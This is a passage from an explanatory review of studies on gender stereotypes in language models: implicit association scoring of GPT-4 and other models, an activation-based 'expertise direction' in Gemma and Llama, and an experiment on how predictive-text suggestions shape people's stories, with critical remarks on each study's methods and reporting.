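Developers have since trained their models to avoid stereotypes in direct answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several standard tests and found almost no bias. One test asks questions that invite a stereotyped guess but cannot be answered from the text provided. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

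The researchers then used an indirect test based on the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task that psychologists used to study brilliance. A model's response time means little here, so they asked for the associations themselves. A typical prompt lists words about weddings and offices in random order and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score, which they set out in an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), works like this:

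score = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) – 1

The score is 1 if every word goes to the stereotypical name, 0 if the words are evenly mixed, and –1 if every word goes to the other name.

In an example with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities and "boy" to five of seven sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 – 1, or 0.43. Bai and colleagues describe this as a 250% greater likelihood of associating science with boys, but five is 2.5 times as many as two, or 150% more. One such response could easily be chance, since assigning each subject by coin toss would match the stereotype for at least 10 of the 14 subjects about 9% of the time. The pattern across many prompts is much stronger evidence, and all eight models in the study associated science with boys. They included two versions of Anthropic's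 Claude 3 and several models based on Meta's Llama. On average, the models also associated women more with the home and with words for powerlessness.

None of the 21 stereotypes in the study was about brilliance, but GPT-4's answer fits a stereotype about brilliance at least as well as one about science. It gave boys mathematics and physics but also two humanities, philosophy and history, and it gave girls two sciences, biology and chemistry. Mathematics and philosophy are standard examples of fields where people believe that success takes raw talent. Testing this properly would require many such lists, with subjects chosen according to how strongly academics in each field hold that belief.

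In a second test, the models had to make decisions. GPT-4, for example, wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben, and six of the other seven models had a similar bias. Averaged over all the stereotypes, the bias in decisions was weaker than the bias in word associations.

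Asking a model to compare two people strongly affects the measured bias. When Bai and colleagues described only one student and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 was nearly as favorable to women studying science (91%) as to women studying humanities (100%). But if the model has to give one subject to a woman and the other to a man, even a slight preference can determine every answer. A forced choice can therefore detect a small bias but also make it look large.

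Bai and colleagues also found that the word associations predicted GPT-4's decisions. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, across all the kinds of stereotype they tested. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in response to a single prompt, one after the other. It may have given Julia the wedding workshop because that matched the text it had just produced, which put her name next to the wedding words. The link would be more convincing if it also appeared when the two tasks were given in separate prompts.

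The sorting task also encourages a stereotyped answer, because it gives the model little other information than two names and two groups of words. Bai and colleagues do not consider a complete lack of stereotyped associations necessarily desirable, since a model without them might be unable to recognize a stereotype. Their results show that the models can still produce these associations when a task calls for them, but not how strongly the associations affect an ordinary story.

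### A direction for expertise

Both of those tests rely on what a model writes. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can read if the model's parameters are public. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) read the activations of three small models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

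The researchers wrote one set of sentences as if by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another as if by beginners. They averaged the model's activations for each set and subtracted the beginners' average from the experts'. The result, e, is a direction in the activations that runs from beginner to expert. Lucy and Bamman built their axis of weak to strong words in much the same way, but used the vectors of single words.

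To measure how expert a user appears to the model, Fuentes and Mueller took the activations h at the end of the user's message and calculated how far they extend in this direction:

expertise score = (h · e) / |e|

In a made-up model with only two activations, let e be (4, 3), which has length 5. A message with activations (10, 5) scores (40 + 15) / 5 = 11, and one with activations (10, 0) scores 8, so the first user would count as more expert.

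The researchers also changed the activations to test whether the direction affects what the models do. Adding multiples of e raised the reading level of the models' answers, with longer sentences and less common words, and subtracting e lowered it. In a separate task, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an information technology job. Subtracting e cut the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 24.8%, and Llama's from 95.3% to 41.2%. The evidence that the direction represents competence in hiring is weaker for Llama, because the applicants the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

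For the main comparison, the researchers took 100 questions about each of 20 professions and added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman" or "For reference, I'm a man". They compared the expertise scores, which come from inside the model, with the reading level of its answers. If the scores were lower for women but the answers were equally complex, the model would have a gender bias that a test of its answers would miss.

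Fuentes and Mueller are inconsistent about whether the expertise score varied with gender. In the main text, they write that the score responded to both gender and race, while the reading level hardly responded to either. In the caption of the chart with these results, however, they report no significant differences between gender and race groups, without limiting this to the reading level. The examples in the text concern race and income, so they do not settle whether the score varied with gender.

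The same conflict appears in the hiring task. The main text describes differences between demographic groups in the internal signals, while an appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either the expertise scores or the hiring rates. In the appendix, the smaller Gemma model's average expertise scores were 34.94 for Black women, 34.91 for white women, 35.05 for Black men and 35.07 for white men, so men's scores were less than half a percent higher. In the larger Gemma model, Black women scored slightly higher than Black men, but white women scored slightly lower than white men.

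The safest reading is that the study found no reliable overall difference between women and men. In the question task, gender differences varied by profession and model, and some went against the usual stereotype. In the larger Gemma model, Black and Hispanic women had higher expertise scores than other groups, while white men had considerably lower ones. The study gives good reasons to examine models' internals as well as their answers, but it does not show that these models represent women as less competent.

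The method also does not measure an association with brilliance, since people can acquire expertise by studying. Researchers could adapt it by contrasting sentences about gifted people with sentences about equally successful people who worked hard, then testing whether "she" and "he" produce different scores. On models with public parameters, this would test brilliance bias more directly than counting words in finished stories.

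### Suggestions that people can reject

Reducing bias in a model's text would matter less if people corrected stereotypes themselves, or if they reintroduced them. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested whether people do either when using predictive text, the phone feature that suggests the next word. They had 414 people write 2,865 short stories on their phones, each continuing a given opening. Seventy-four people wrote without suggestions, and the other 340 saw up to three at a time from a Llama model. For each story, the researchers told the model either to follow a stereotype or to contradict it, for example by suggesting that a president was a man or a woman.

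The table covers three characters whose gender the opening did not specify. It gives the share of women among characters whose gender was clear from the story, calculated from the published ratios.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective's partner | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| A president | 6% | 3% | 30% |
| A doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |

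Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference compared with no suggestions. Counter-stereotyped suggestions significantly reduced the number of men or increased the number of women for all three characters, but women never outnumbered men. In the stories about detectives and presidents, writers were less likely to accept a suggested word if it would make the character a woman.

In stories about presidents, some writers apparently resisted the counter-stereotyped suggestions by leaving the president's gender unstated instead of writing "she". The published ratios and sample sizes imply that 44 of the 74 presidents were men and 3 were women when writers had no suggestions. With counter-stereotyped suggestions, 57 of 162 were men and 24 were women. Men's share of all the stories thus fell by about 24 percentage points, but women's rose by only 11, as the share of stories that never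 revealed the president's gender grew from 36% to 50%.

As with the instructions to GPT-3, the suggestions changed characters' gender more than the rest of their portrayal. Only 22 of 412 presidents were threatening, including 8 of the 162 in stories where the model suggested a threatening president. When the model suggested a threatening woman, people wrote more female presidents than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent. In some of the other scenarios, stories written with suggestions portrayed women more positively than men but with less agency, the same combination that Shihadeh and colleagues reported for GPT-3.

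A developer who wants a certain gender balance in people's stories would therefore have to overshoot it in the model's suggestions. Women make up 26.3% of detectives in the United States, but Baumler and Daumé estimate that the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time for the finished stories to match that figure. The estimate assumes that the effect of the suggestions grows linearly between the two extremes they tested.

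The researchers who audited GPT-3 worried that its stories would reinforce stereotypes. In this experiment, most of the stereotyping came from the writers, and a biased model added little that was measurable. This is somewhat reassuring about predictive text, but the group without suggestions was small and had only three female presidents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

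Baumler and Daumé's study is less reassuring about stories that a model writes in full, as GPT-3 did in the audits, because no writer can reject "he" or choose a different plot. Single-word suggestions are also a weak influence even among writing tools, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions did more to change the opinions people expressed. Their study also measured what people wrote, not what readers came to believe.
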